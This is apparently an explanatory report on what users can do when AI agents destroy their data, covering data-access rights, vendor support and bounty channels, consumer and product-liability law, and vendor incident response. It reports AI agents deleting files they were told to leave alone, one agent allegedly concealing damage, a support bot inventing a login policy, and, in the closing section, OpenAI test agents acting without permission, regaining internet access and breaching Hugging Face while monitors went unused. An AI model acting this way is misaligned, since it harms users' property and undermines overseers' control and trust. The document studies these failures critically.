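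Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), individuals can also ask a company for a copy of their personal data. This would normally include prompts linked to their account, but not necessarily technical records about the model. The company can withhold material to protect trade secrets or other people's rights. A business generally can't use this right to obtain its own data, but it may be able to seek disclosure in court if the vendor won't cooperate.

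An access request alone is a poor way to preserve evidence. A company normally has a month to answer and can take up to two months more for a complicated request, so a log kept for 30 days may be deleted before the company replies. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require a company to keep personal data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. A user in the EU should cite it in the first message, alongside the request for a copy.

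## Support desks, case numbers and other reporting channels

A request to preserve logs has no effect until it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor each offer several ways to report a problem, but most are meant for billing questions, offensive answers or security flaws. A report that an agent accidentally deleted files may not fit any of these categories.

The gap extends beyond these four companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle outsiders' reports of security flaws. It found that 36% had no channel for such reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

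### Feedback buttons and support desks

The quickest channel is the feedback button next to an answer. Google's is the closest to an incident report, because users who click thumbs-down can choose the label "Took a harmful action". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tried it for *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and received no acknowledgement or way to track the report. Anthropic has a thumbs-down button for reporting issues and an email address for user safety, according to *Anthropic Usage Policy*, ConductAtlas' copy of the company's terms. Feedback may preserve a session record, as described earlier, but it shouldn't be a user's only report.

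A virtual assistant answers first at OpenAI's support desk, and a person may join if it can't resolve the problem. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* lists what users should provide, including the time zone and any request identifiers, but includes no promise of a case number or response time.

Anthropic's support also starts with a bot, called Fin. Whether a customer can then reach a person depends on their plan, according to Anthropic's *How to get support*. Individual subscribers and the owners of business accounts can. Free users mostly can't, and an ordinary member of a Team account has to ask its owner to write on their behalf. On the Enterprise plan, owners choose who may contact a person. Anthropic's *Designate support contacts for human support* warns that if an owner turns off access to human support, nobody in the organisation has it. An employee whose agent deletes a shared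 folder on a Friday evening could therefore wait until Monday before anyone at Anthropic reads the report. A business can reduce this risk by making sure in advance that whoever is on call has access to human support.

Anthropic says response times "vary by plan and by the severity of the issue". It keeps each case in one conversation and emails its replies, so the user has a dated record. Opening a second request usually delays the answer, because staff have to sort out the duplicate.

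Vecchioni (2026), in *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond*, describes asking about a billing problem on 7 March. Fin, an AI support agent, replied within two minutes and suggested a refund process that didn't cover the charges. Vecchioni asked for a human and received an automatic notice that a team member would reply as soon as possible. Two follow-ups that month went unanswered, and no human had replied by 8 April. The case shows that an automatic acknowledgement is of little use without a date for the next reply, but it is one customer's billing dispute and doesn't show how Anthropic handles destroyed data.

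A customer who loses access to their account has even fewer options. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off about 60 employees at Belo from Claude, citing an unspecified breach of its usage policy. The only way to appeal was a Google Form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Other users said they had been filling in the same form for months. Belo's chief executive complained on X, and access returned after 15 hours. The suspension was apparently a false positive, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the publicity sped up the reversal.

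Belo's case was an account dispute, but an agent's misbehaviour could plausibly trigger a similar suspension. The agent's owner would then lose the normal support route just when they needed to report an incident. Anthropic says it can still help people export their data if they can't log in, so an export is a sensible first request.

### When the support bot is wrong

In April 2025 some Cursor customers found that switching devices logged them out. One contacted support, and an AI bot named "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, Fortune reported. The bot had made up the policy. Its email described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to eWeek.

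Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's developer, apologised on Reddit. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company refunded the developer who had raised the problem, started labelling AI replies, and traced the logouts to a software fault that appeared on slow connections. The company kept AI as the first filter for support emails.

The bot had received a report of a real fault and explained it away. Customers discovered the mistake because they compared their experiences in public. Someone who loses files while working alone at home can't do that, and might accept a bot's claim that the deletion was normal or permanent. Labels give users a reason to doubt such a claim, but they don't get the report to an engineer. Users should ask for a person to confirm in writing anything a bot tells them about company policy or data recovery.

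### Public posts and private attention

After Shumer posted about his lost files, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted him and offered help, Ticong reports. The Windows user who reported the August deletion on OpenAI's forum got no visible reply from the company.

OpenAI's *Need help?* tells forum users that the site is "not monitored for customer account or billing issues". It doesn't mention lost files. Someone apparently from support answered the Windows thread in March, but users can't rely on getting a reply on the forum. In *What have y'all found to be the best way to get help*, one user said the support bot had ended the conversation three times. Another advised assuming that support was "completely and utterly useless". Satisfied customers seldom start such threads, so the threads are poor evidence of how often support fails.

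Lemkin and Crane also reached chief executives through X. An investor or founder with a large following can get a senior person's attention within hours, however serious or minor the loss. Posting publicly is understandable, but users should send a private report first and keep logs out of the post.

Public issue trackers are a better option for people without an audience. Codex's tracker is on GitHub, a code-sharing site that gives each issue a number and a page where other users can add their own cases. Cursor's GitHub page sends people to its forum instead and says that staff check issues there on a best-effort basis, according to Agent Safehouse's *Cursor Agent*.

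The forum is not obviously more reliable. In late October 2026, Cursor's thread list (Cursor, 2026) included a user's claim that an agent had wiped their PC and concealed the damage, which had seven replies. Another user's complaint of getting no human answer to critical security questions after at least four attempts had no replies. The titles alone don't establish what happened in either case. But the forum can sometimes get users a reply when email doesn't. Someone who had emailed support many times without an answer was asked "Hey, what's your question?" after starting the thread *How does one get in contact with Cursor support team?*

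### Security addresses and bug bounties

Vendors make their firmest promises to people who report security flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises to acknowledge these reports within three business days, and Cursor promises to do so within five, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices*. Neither company makes the same promise to customers who report missing files.

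Anthropic's policy covers technical vulnerabilities and excludes problems with the model's responses. It directs safety issues to the user safety address. Anthropic also has a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and the rules it published for this in May 2026 give a different address for safety issues. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, partly because developers often have two or three addresses.

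Under the bounty rules, users are also responsible for some of what an agent does. In one mode, Claude Code can edit any file in the working folder without asking, and other software may then run the edited files. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a vulnerability, because the user turned the mode on. That is a fair way to decide whether to pay a researcher, but a poor answer to a customer who has lost work, because turning off a confirmation prompt doesn't authorise the agent to ignore its instructions.

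The best channel for reporting accidents is the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March. It accepts reports of potentially harmful actions by an agent if they show "plausible and material harm", even when no attacker is involved. Shumer's deletion appears to qualify. For attacks that hijack an agent through hidden text, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI didn't apply that threshold to other harmful actions, which is sensible because a rare fault would never meet it.

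Longpre and colleagues found that Google's bounty for AI vulnerabilities accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack the company defines, and that Google directs reports about content to other channels. A user reporting an accidental deletion that wasn't caused by a security flaw would probably have to use the thumbs-down button or ordinary support.

This table compares the main channels by what the vendors promise publicly:

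| Channel | Who reads it | Case number | Response time | Accidental harm by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's thumbs-down | Not stated | None | None | Has its own label |
| OpenAI support | A bot, then perhaps a person | None promised | None | Not excluded |
| Anthropic support | A bot, then staff for some customers | None promised | Varies | Not excluded |
| Anthropic Enterprise contacts | Support staff | None promised | Priority on some plans | Not excluded |
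| Anthropic's user safety address | Not stated | None promised | None | Not mentioned, but a reasonable fit |
| Codex issue tracker | Other users and the Codex team | Issue number | None | Users report it there |
| Cursor's forum | Other users, perhaps staff | Thread address only | None | Users report it there |
| Anthropic's security form | Anthropic, through the platform HackerOne | Report number | 3 business days | Only if a security flaw caused it |
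| Cursor's security address | Not stated | None promised | 5 business days | Only if a security flaw caused it |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Safety and security bounty teams | None promised | None | Yes, if the harm is plausible and material |

A promised response time doesn't guarantee a response. The security company Mindgard reported on 15 December 2025 that Cursor could run a malicious program hidden in a project folder. Cursor answered only after a public LinkedIn post, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. Its security chief blamed a broken automation for the delay. The report was then closed as out of scope, and HackerOne reopened it after Mindgard objected. Researchers said the flaw was still unpatched seven months after the first report, according to The Stack.

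Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) argues that customers decide which projects and tools to bring into the program, so such flaws generally fall outside the bounty. That scope determined whether Cursor owed Mindgard a reward, but the flaw still needed fixing, and Cursor fixed it in August. The company also admitted that it hadn't "close[d] the loop" with the researcher in time.

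### What a user can reasonably ask for

A case number lets the user and several teams refer to the same report. Providing one takes almost no effort, because support software normally creates it anyway. If the vendor won't give one, the user can quote the session identifier and the date of the first message in every follow-up.

An employee can acknowledge a report in a few minutes. At five minutes each, 100 reports would take one person about a day. In the reply, the employee should describe the problem as they understand it and state whether the vendor has suspended deletion of the logs.

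**A severity level** also takes little extra work to provide, since the vendor needs one to decide what to handle first. Some users will dispute their level, which takes staff time, but users who know it can correct a mistake, for instance by explaining that the backup is gone too.

**A date for the next update** is easy for a vendor to promise, as long as the vendor may report that it has found nothing new. It is much harder to promise when a fix will be ready before anyone knows the cause.

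To produce a written finding, an engineer has to retrieve the logs, identify the command and work out why it ran. If that took ten hours per case, investigating 100 reports a day would occupy about 125 people full-time. Someone who has permanently lost important data can reasonably expect a finding, but for an unwanted grocery order, a refund and a sentence about the missed confirmation should be enough.

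**An appeal process** needs a reviewer who didn't make the original decision. The cost is moderate because most users won't appeal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that independent experts review disputed severity ratings for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. For most accidents, a review by another employee would be enough.

Nearly all of this is good practice that a user can request but not demand. A large customer can negotiate response times in its contract, and should check that they cover harm caused by an agent as well as outages. Anthropic offers faster options to some Enterprise customers and can arrange live sessions through their account teams. The three-day and five-day acknowledgements are public commitments to people who report vulnerabilities. They are weaker than contract terms, and Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time.

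Contracts and programme rules can also limit what the person reporting may disclose. Anthropic requires everyone in its invitation-only model safety bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement. For its public bounty, the company asks researchers not to tell anyone about a flaw until it gives written permission. A user who has just lost data may need to tell a hosting company, colleagues and customers immediately, so it is better to tell them and report through support before considering a bounty.

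### A standard report for every affected vendor

In 2025 more than 30 AI researchers proposed a new system for reporting flaws, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Shayne Longpre of MIT was the lead author. He argued that reports either vanish into a developer's inbox or become public shaming on social media, and that neither reliably gets a flaw fixed. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes three recommendations:

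- a standard report form, with rules for good-faith research such as protecting privacy and doing no harm to users
- protection from lawsuits and account bans for researchers who follow those rules
- a coordination centre that passes reports to affected developers and tracks what they do about them

The centre could distribute reports by tag. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. HackerOne supports the proposal, though it earns money from running disclosure programmes.

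FLARE-AI is a working version of the form and the distribution system. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Most collected only the model's name, or left other details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers they also need the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through Cursor. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. Its early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it.

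Those questions suit accidents well. Crane could have named Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor, reported that harm had occurred without an attacker, and sent one report to both vendors. But the recipients are AI developers, security agencies and flaw databases, so Crane would probably have had to contact Railway separately.

The legal protection fits accidents less well because it is meant for people who test systems deliberately and can follow rules from the start. Crane was just trying to run his business. Protection from account bans could still help someone like him, because logs of an agent misusing a token might look like abuse by the customer. Vendors should extend that protection to people who report harm they didn't intend.

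The form also borrows from software security, where a good report lets someone else reproduce the flaw. A user can't safely repeat an accidental deletion, and the agent might behave correctly the second time. For accidents, the session identifier is more useful than steps to reproduce the failure, but FLARE-AI makes it optional.

Sharing reports between vendors could prevent accidents as well as attacks. Coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have each deleted a home directory after mistaking it for something temporary, so each company could have learned from the other's reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The new system had not changed that when it launched in July 2026, because only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

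### Too many reports, and false ones

Vendors have good reason to worry about the volume of reports. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) reported that many submissions concerned problems that don't scale, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that tricks a model. Anthropic's bounty rules let the company close false or theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI. Longpre and colleagues consulted security researchers, who warned that near-identical reports could flood a shared system.

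Making it easier to send one report to many companies could increase the time staff spend on false reports. Zhu and colleagues say that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more, and that effort discourages careless reporters as well as honest ones. If someone could send a false report to 12 vendors in five minutes, and each vendor spent 15 minutes dismissing it, the vendors would lose three hours of staff time in total.

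Accidental deletions are easier to verify than many other failures. If the vendor has kept the session record, an employee or a program can use the session identifier to check whether the agent ran a deletion command. This would quickly expose most invented reports. Customers with zero retention would have to supply their own logs, because the vendor would have no record to check.

Duplicate reports also need different treatment. A bounty programme can reasonably pay only the first person to report a flaw, but a vendor handling incidents needs to count every case to learn how common the fault is, and each user needs an answer about their own files.

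## Refunds, compensation and legal claims

A vendor can explain why an agent deleted a user's files without paying for the damage. How much compensation the user can get depends heavily on whether they were using the agent for work, because the laws that override a vendor's contract mostly protect consumers.

### Four things to ask for

Users who have lost data often ask for "compensation" without saying what it should cover. They could mean any of these:

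- credit for the usage that the agent wasted on doing the damage and trying to repair it
- a refund of some or all of the subscription
- the cost of restoration, such as a recovery firm's fee and the hours people spend rebuilding files
- compensation for data that nobody can restore, or for business lost in the meantime

Customer support can often approve a credit or refund without deciding who was at fault. Masad offered Lemkin a refund within two days of the Replit deletion. Restoration and lost business can cost many times the subscription price, so vendors write their contracts to avoid paying for them. Users should list the refund, restoration costs and lost business separately, and check that accepting a credit doesn't settle the whole claim.

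### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes US customers responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does on their behalf, such as changing software or processing data. Customers also accept that these actions may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic provides the service "as is", without warranties, and gives refunds only when the terms or the law require them. It excludes liability for all kinds of damages as far as the law allows, and caps any liability that remains.

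The versions for Europe and the UK are milder:

| Term | US | European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranties | None | None beyond legal rights | None beyond legal rights |
| Liability cap | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or £100, whichever is greater |
| Commercial use | Allowed on paid plans | Forbidden | Forbidden |
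| Lost business | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Courts | San Francisco | Ireland, or the customer's local courts | England, or the customer's home courts within the UK |

The ban on commercial use could affect many freelancers. A developer in Spain who uses a paid personal plan on a client's project has broken the contract even before the agent makes a mistake. The US version, by contrast, also covers companies that use Claude Pro.

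US customers agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs from claims related to actions Claude takes for them. If Claude deleted records belonging to a user's client and the client sued Anthropic, Anthropic could try to make the user pay those costs.

Businesses that use Anthropic's API have a separate commercial contract. The 2025 version limited damages to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits and lost data.

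None of the three versions of Anthropic's consumer terms requires arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 required it, although new users could opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Those terms also capped liability at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever was greater. Vendors revise their terms often, so users should save the version that applied on the day of the loss.

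### Consumer law in the UK

Anthropic tells its UK customers, "Nothing in these Terms affects your statutory rights." If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the most useful of those rights is in section 46 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, which applies when digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content. If reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage, the supplier must repair it or pay for it. Repairing the damage means restoring the customer's files, not just fixing the software.

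Trading Standards' *Digital Content* (2015), government guidance for businesses, gives the example of an app for organising music and photos that deletes them because of a bug. Something similar happened to the developer who asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's computer. But section 46 covers only content that belongs to the consumer who has the contract, and the lost photos were his wife's. In the UK, she would probably have needed to bring her own negligence claim.

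The consumer has to prove both that the product caused the damage and that the supplier was careless. The product that seems responsible may not be. In one public bug report, a developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly erasing unsaved changes, then discovered that a tool they had built was doing it. The supplier has no legal duty to investigate, though the guidance encourages suppliers to help when they hold information the consumer lacks. A consumer with a copy of the session record is therefore in a much better position than one who can show only that files are missing.

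*Compensation for damage to device or to other digital content*, part of the Act's official explanatory notes, says that courts will judge a supplier's care against the standards of the profession. A supplier needn't test every configuration of a customer's computer, but it should test for ordinary customer behaviour. The guidance describes a photo app whose maker tested it only with pictures taken on the tablet. If the app deletes photos that someone imports from a camera, the customer may have a good case, because many people import photos.

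Payment under section 46 covers the damage but not losses that follow from it, such as a missed deadline. The supplier has 14 days to pay after agreeing that the customer is entitled to a payment. Free users can also claim if they have a contract.

Paying customers also have a right to digital content of satisfactory quality that matches its description. If the content falls short, they can ask the supplier to fix it and, if that fails, to refund up to the full price. They may also be able to claim damages. A contract can't exclude or limit these quality rights, so Anthropic's cap shouldn't reduce a claim based on them. The cap can limit a section 46 claim only if a court considers it fair.

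UK courts don't appear to have decided whether an agent that runs partly in the cloud is digital content, a service or both. As a fallback, a claimant could rely on the Act's separate rules for services, which also require reasonable care and skill.

### Consumer law in the EU

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives consumers a similar set of remedies when a digital product or service doesn't conform to the contract. The supplier must first fix it for free. If that is impossible, takes too long or fails, the consumer can have the price reduced or end the contract. The consumer can skip the repair if the fault is serious enough. Irish law governs Anthropic's European consumer contract. legalguide.ie's *Consumer Digital Contracts* explains that, under Ireland's version of the directive, the product must have the agreed quality and functionality and suit the agreed purpose.

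"Repair" in this directive means making the agent work properly. This is narrower than in section 46, because the vendor doesn't have to recover anyone's files. The directive leaves damages to each country's contract law, so a Dutch and a Polish customer with identical losses may receive different amounts.

The burden of proof is more favourable to the customer than in the UK. For a continuing subscription, the supplier must prove that the service conformed to the contract during the period when the problem appeared. But the customer has to cooperate, as far as reasonably necessary, in finding out whether their own computer caused the problem, and the burden of proof can shift to them if they refuse.

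EU consumers can cancel a new subscription within 14 days without giving a reason, although Anthropic may keep part of the price for the service already used.

### Australia and the United States

In March 2026 the Australian user who had lost months of work to Codex sent OpenAI a formal claim for destroyed intellectual property, lost income, subscription costs and computer repairs, according to the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user relied on the Australian Consumer Law's guarantees of acceptable quality and fitness for purpose, and on its ban on misleading conduct. They pointed out that OpenAI had advertised a "native agent sandbox" for the Windows app.

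Australian law gives small businesses unusually strong protection. A buyer generally counts as a consumer if the product cost no more than A$100,000, whatever they use it for, so this user could qualify even though the lost projects were their main source of income. A successful claimant can recover reasonably foreseeable losses as well as the price. A supplier can't exclude the consumer guarantees, but it can sometimes limit the remedy to a repair or replacement if people don't ordinarily buy the product for personal use. OpenAI could argue that this exception covers a coding agent.

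The argument about misleading advertising is weaker because the user was in full-access mode, which removes the sandbox. It would be much stronger if the user had entered that mode by accident. The user might also have relied on the separate guarantee that a supplier will provide services with due care and skill, which the post doesn't mention.

US customers have less protection. Most states let sellers disclaim implied promises of quality with a conspicuous phrase such as "as is". Under the economic loss rule, courts generally refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial harm between parties to a contract. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

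Misleading advertising is often a more promising basis for a US claim. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers false statements about goods and services for personal use, and consumers can't waive its protection by accepting a contract. A customer would need to point to a specific promise that proved untrue, such as Cursor's claim that its guardrails could stop destructive commands, rather than to general praise for a product.

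For small amounts, procedure matters more than legal theory. An individual can claim up to $12,500 in a California small claims court without a lawyer, while most companies can claim only $6,250. A credit card holder can also dispute a charge, normally within 60 days of the statement. A dispute recovers at most the price paid, and it works better for a service that was never delivered than for one that worked badly. Anthropic can't process a refund while a dispute is pending, so it makes sense to ask for a refund before disputing the charge.

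### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) changes the law for consumers whose data an agent destroys. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 that were not written with software in mind. Under the new rules, a manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* give the date as 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to 8 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

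Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product, and the recitals add that this applies to AI systems and cloud software. Free and open-source software is excluded if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

Article 6 counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage only if the owner doesn't use the data for professional purposes. According to the recitals, this excludes data used even partly for work. But the directive excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. If an agent made a laptop overheat and fail, an owner who used it for both work and family photos could claim for the laptop and the photos, but not for the client files.

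Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the new EU rules. A claimant doesn't need a contract with the manufacturer, so the woman whose photos Claude Cowork deleted could have claimed in her own name if she had lived in the EU and the rules had applied.

Article 9 helps claimants when only the vendor holds the logs. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

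The duty covers only evidence the manufacturer still has, so an early request to preserve logs remains essential.

Under Article 10, a court must also presume a defect in these situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

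The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. However, Article 15 prevents it from excluding or limiting this liability by contract, so Anthropic's €100 minimum cap would not limit such a claim.

The start date will be hard to apply to agents that change every week. A substantial modification can turn existing software into a new product, but a small update may not. An agent released in November could therefore stay under the old rules for some time if it receives only small updates. Replacing its model would be more likely to bring it under the new rules.

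### How Claude Code deleted 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data told Claude Code to work only on copies. According to InternetUA, the agent completed 10 of its 11 jobs without a problem.

The last job was to rebuild the test area, which contained 614 directory junctions (folder pointers) to the live project. According to Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, Claude Code wrote its own clean-up script, which followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. This warning was more useful to him than the Replit agent's vague first answer had been to Lemkin.

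He used Git, but it stored earlier versions of his files on the same computer, and the script destroyed those too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files' contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that developers on Reddit criticised him for having no remote backup.

In court, the session record and the script would matter far more than press coverage such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which describes the deletion as alleged.

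### One claim, worked through for a consumer and a business

Suppose the same thing happened to two customers in Ireland. One analyses stock options as a hobby on a consumer plan. The other is a small company on Anthropic's commercial terms. All the amounts below are assumptions and don't come from the September case:

- Each pays €100 a month and has subscribed for a year.
- The failed job used a tenth of the month's allowance, worth €10.
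- A recovery firm charges €600, and 40 hours of rebuilding remain.
- The company pays its staff €60 an hour and loses €5,000 because it delivers a project late.

| Item | Consumer | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted usage | €10 | €10 |
| Rest of the month's subscription | €90 | €90 |
| Restoration | €600, plus 40 unpaid hours | €3,000 |
| Lost business | €0 | €5,000 |
| **Total** | **€700** | **€8,100** |
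| Cap in the contract | €600 | €1,200 |

The consumer has a good claim to the €100 for the month, because an agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone doesn't do what a customer can reasonably expect. The €600 for the recovery firm is less certain, since it depends on Irish rules about damages. Anthropic would say the cap limits the total to €600, but its European terms exempt from the cap any liability it can't lawfully restrict, including the right to a service of satisfactory quality. The consumer could reasonably ask for the whole €700. They could also ask for something for the 40 hours, but shouldn't count on getting it.

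If the agent had reached the market after 8 December, the consumer could claim the €600 under the product liability rules without proving carelessness, and no cap would apply. Those rules don't compensate for the defective product itself, so the consumer would still need a contract claim to recover the €100.

The business lost more than 11 times as much but is in a much weaker position. The exclusion for lost profits removes the €5,000. Anthropic could also argue that the €3,000 is compensation for lost data, which would leave only the €100. Even if the business won that argument, the cap would limit it to €1,200, which is about 15% of its loss and would pay for less than five hours of a lawyer's time at €250 an hour.

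A business can sometimes challenge the liability exclusions in a supplier's contract. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts strike down unreasonable terms in a supplier's standard contract, although it exempts some international contracts. For most small companies, it would be more realistic to ask for a goodwill payment, check their own insurance, or negotiate a higher liability cap before giving an agent access to anything valuable.

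So the real developer's rights could depend on why he was studying stock options. If he sold the software or traded for a living, he would be in a similar position to the company in the example. If he was studying them partly for work and partly out of interest, the new directive would still exclude his data.

### The vendor's likely defences

**The user chose full access.** This argument is strong when the user understood the setting and the setting obviously allows that kind of harm. Someone who turns off approvals can hardly complain that the agent didn't ask. But the setting doesn't cancel the user's instructions, which in the September case put the originals off limits.

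If the developer had created the junctions himself, Anthropic could argue that he had connected the test area to the live files and should have warned the agent. But junctions are a standard feature of Windows, so a vendor that sells a coding agent for Windows should expect them.

A vendor may argue that it warned the customer, since the contract says that the agent's actions may go wrong and a system card may describe the exact tendency that caused the loss. Under UK law, a warning counts only if the supplier specifically drew the problem to the customer's attention before the contract was made. The EU's Digital Content Directive is stricter and requires the customer to accept the particular shortcoming expressly and separately. A sentence deep in a technical document, or a single checkbox accepting all the terms, would probably fail both tests.

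According to the recitals to the new product liability rules, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. In a negligence case, the warning may help the claimant by showing that the vendor foresaw the danger.

**The user had no backup.** This defence is the most likely of the three to reduce a payment. Article 13 of the new directive lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, and most legal systems have a similar rule. A court that blamed the hobbyist for half the loss would cut the €600 to €300.

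It would be fairer to estimate what a backup would have saved. The missing remote copy didn't cause the deletion, so it shouldn't affect the refund, but it did slow the recovery. If a copy from the night before would have cut the company's rebuilding time from 40 hours to four, the company would still have paid €240 of the €2,400 in wages, but probably not the recovery firm's €600 fee.

What counts as a reasonable precaution also depends on the user. Vendors can fairly expect professional developers to keep a backup elsewhere, because developers know they should. It is less fair to expect this of someone who bought an agent because the vendor promised it would handle the technical work.

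A user with a good backup, such as Baude's Dropbox copy, may have little loss to claim for. According to the recitals of the new EU rules, losing data does not automatically count as a financial loss if the owner can retrieve it free of charge.

### Court decisions

There appears to be no public court decision or settlement over data or money that a user lost because of an AI agent. The Australian claim against OpenAI has no reported outcome. AI CERTs, a certification company, describes a US lawsuit over how much usage Claude subscribers received for $100, not over anything an agent destroyed. Vendors may have settled some cases privately.

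The closest well-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involves a chatbot. A customer bought full-price tickets after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount later. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

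That ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It also involved an airline using a chatbot to deal with its own customers, whereas an agent's vendor would argue that the user was directing the agent. But the tribunal's reasoning makes it difficult for any company to blame the software itself, and the case shows that a person can pursue a loss of a few hundred dollars without a full trial.

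## How a vendor should organise its response

A vendor needs people who can recognise an incident, stop the agent and find the cause, because paying a user for lost files doesn't stop the agent from deleting somebody else's. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had such people and a written response plan, but it still took weeks to connect what its teams had seen.

### The signs OpenAI did not connect

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security test reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* give this sequence:

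- **Late May:** An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The testing continued.
- **5 July:** Heavy use by agents had crashed an internal software service. Engineers opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents regained internet access, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.
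- **11 July:** Agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident. It said so publicly the next day.

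OpenAI discovered its part in the incident nine days after the first breach, and after the victim had gone public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points to monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

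The more instructive failure came earlier, when the leaders of the 5 July response didn't know that agents had been exchanging messages, although another team had seen this in late May. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume.

Outsiders can't tell whether the team in May raised the alarm and got no answer, or didn't think the activity mattered. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Staff need a way to go over their managers' heads if managers ignored a warning, or clearer rules about what to report if nobody saw that the activity was important.

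OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Even if it is right, the observation in May could have given six weeks of warning.

### Why agent failures fall between teams

Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's folder during an ordinary task. The support team sees a customer who wants files back, and may close the ticket once the files are restored or found to be unrecoverable. The security team looks for an intruder and finds none. A safety team that mostly handles dangerous requests finds that the customer made none. The people who train the model see one mistake among millions of sessions, and might correct it in a version due months later.

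Each team can behave sensibly while nobody stops the agent from deleting another folder. Written policies can reinforce the divisions between teams. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, for example, covers security flaws in its products but excludes problems with a model's behaviour and directs reports of them to other channels.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with its own incident. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers didn't intend. The technical report says that new kinds of agent behaviour may not fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

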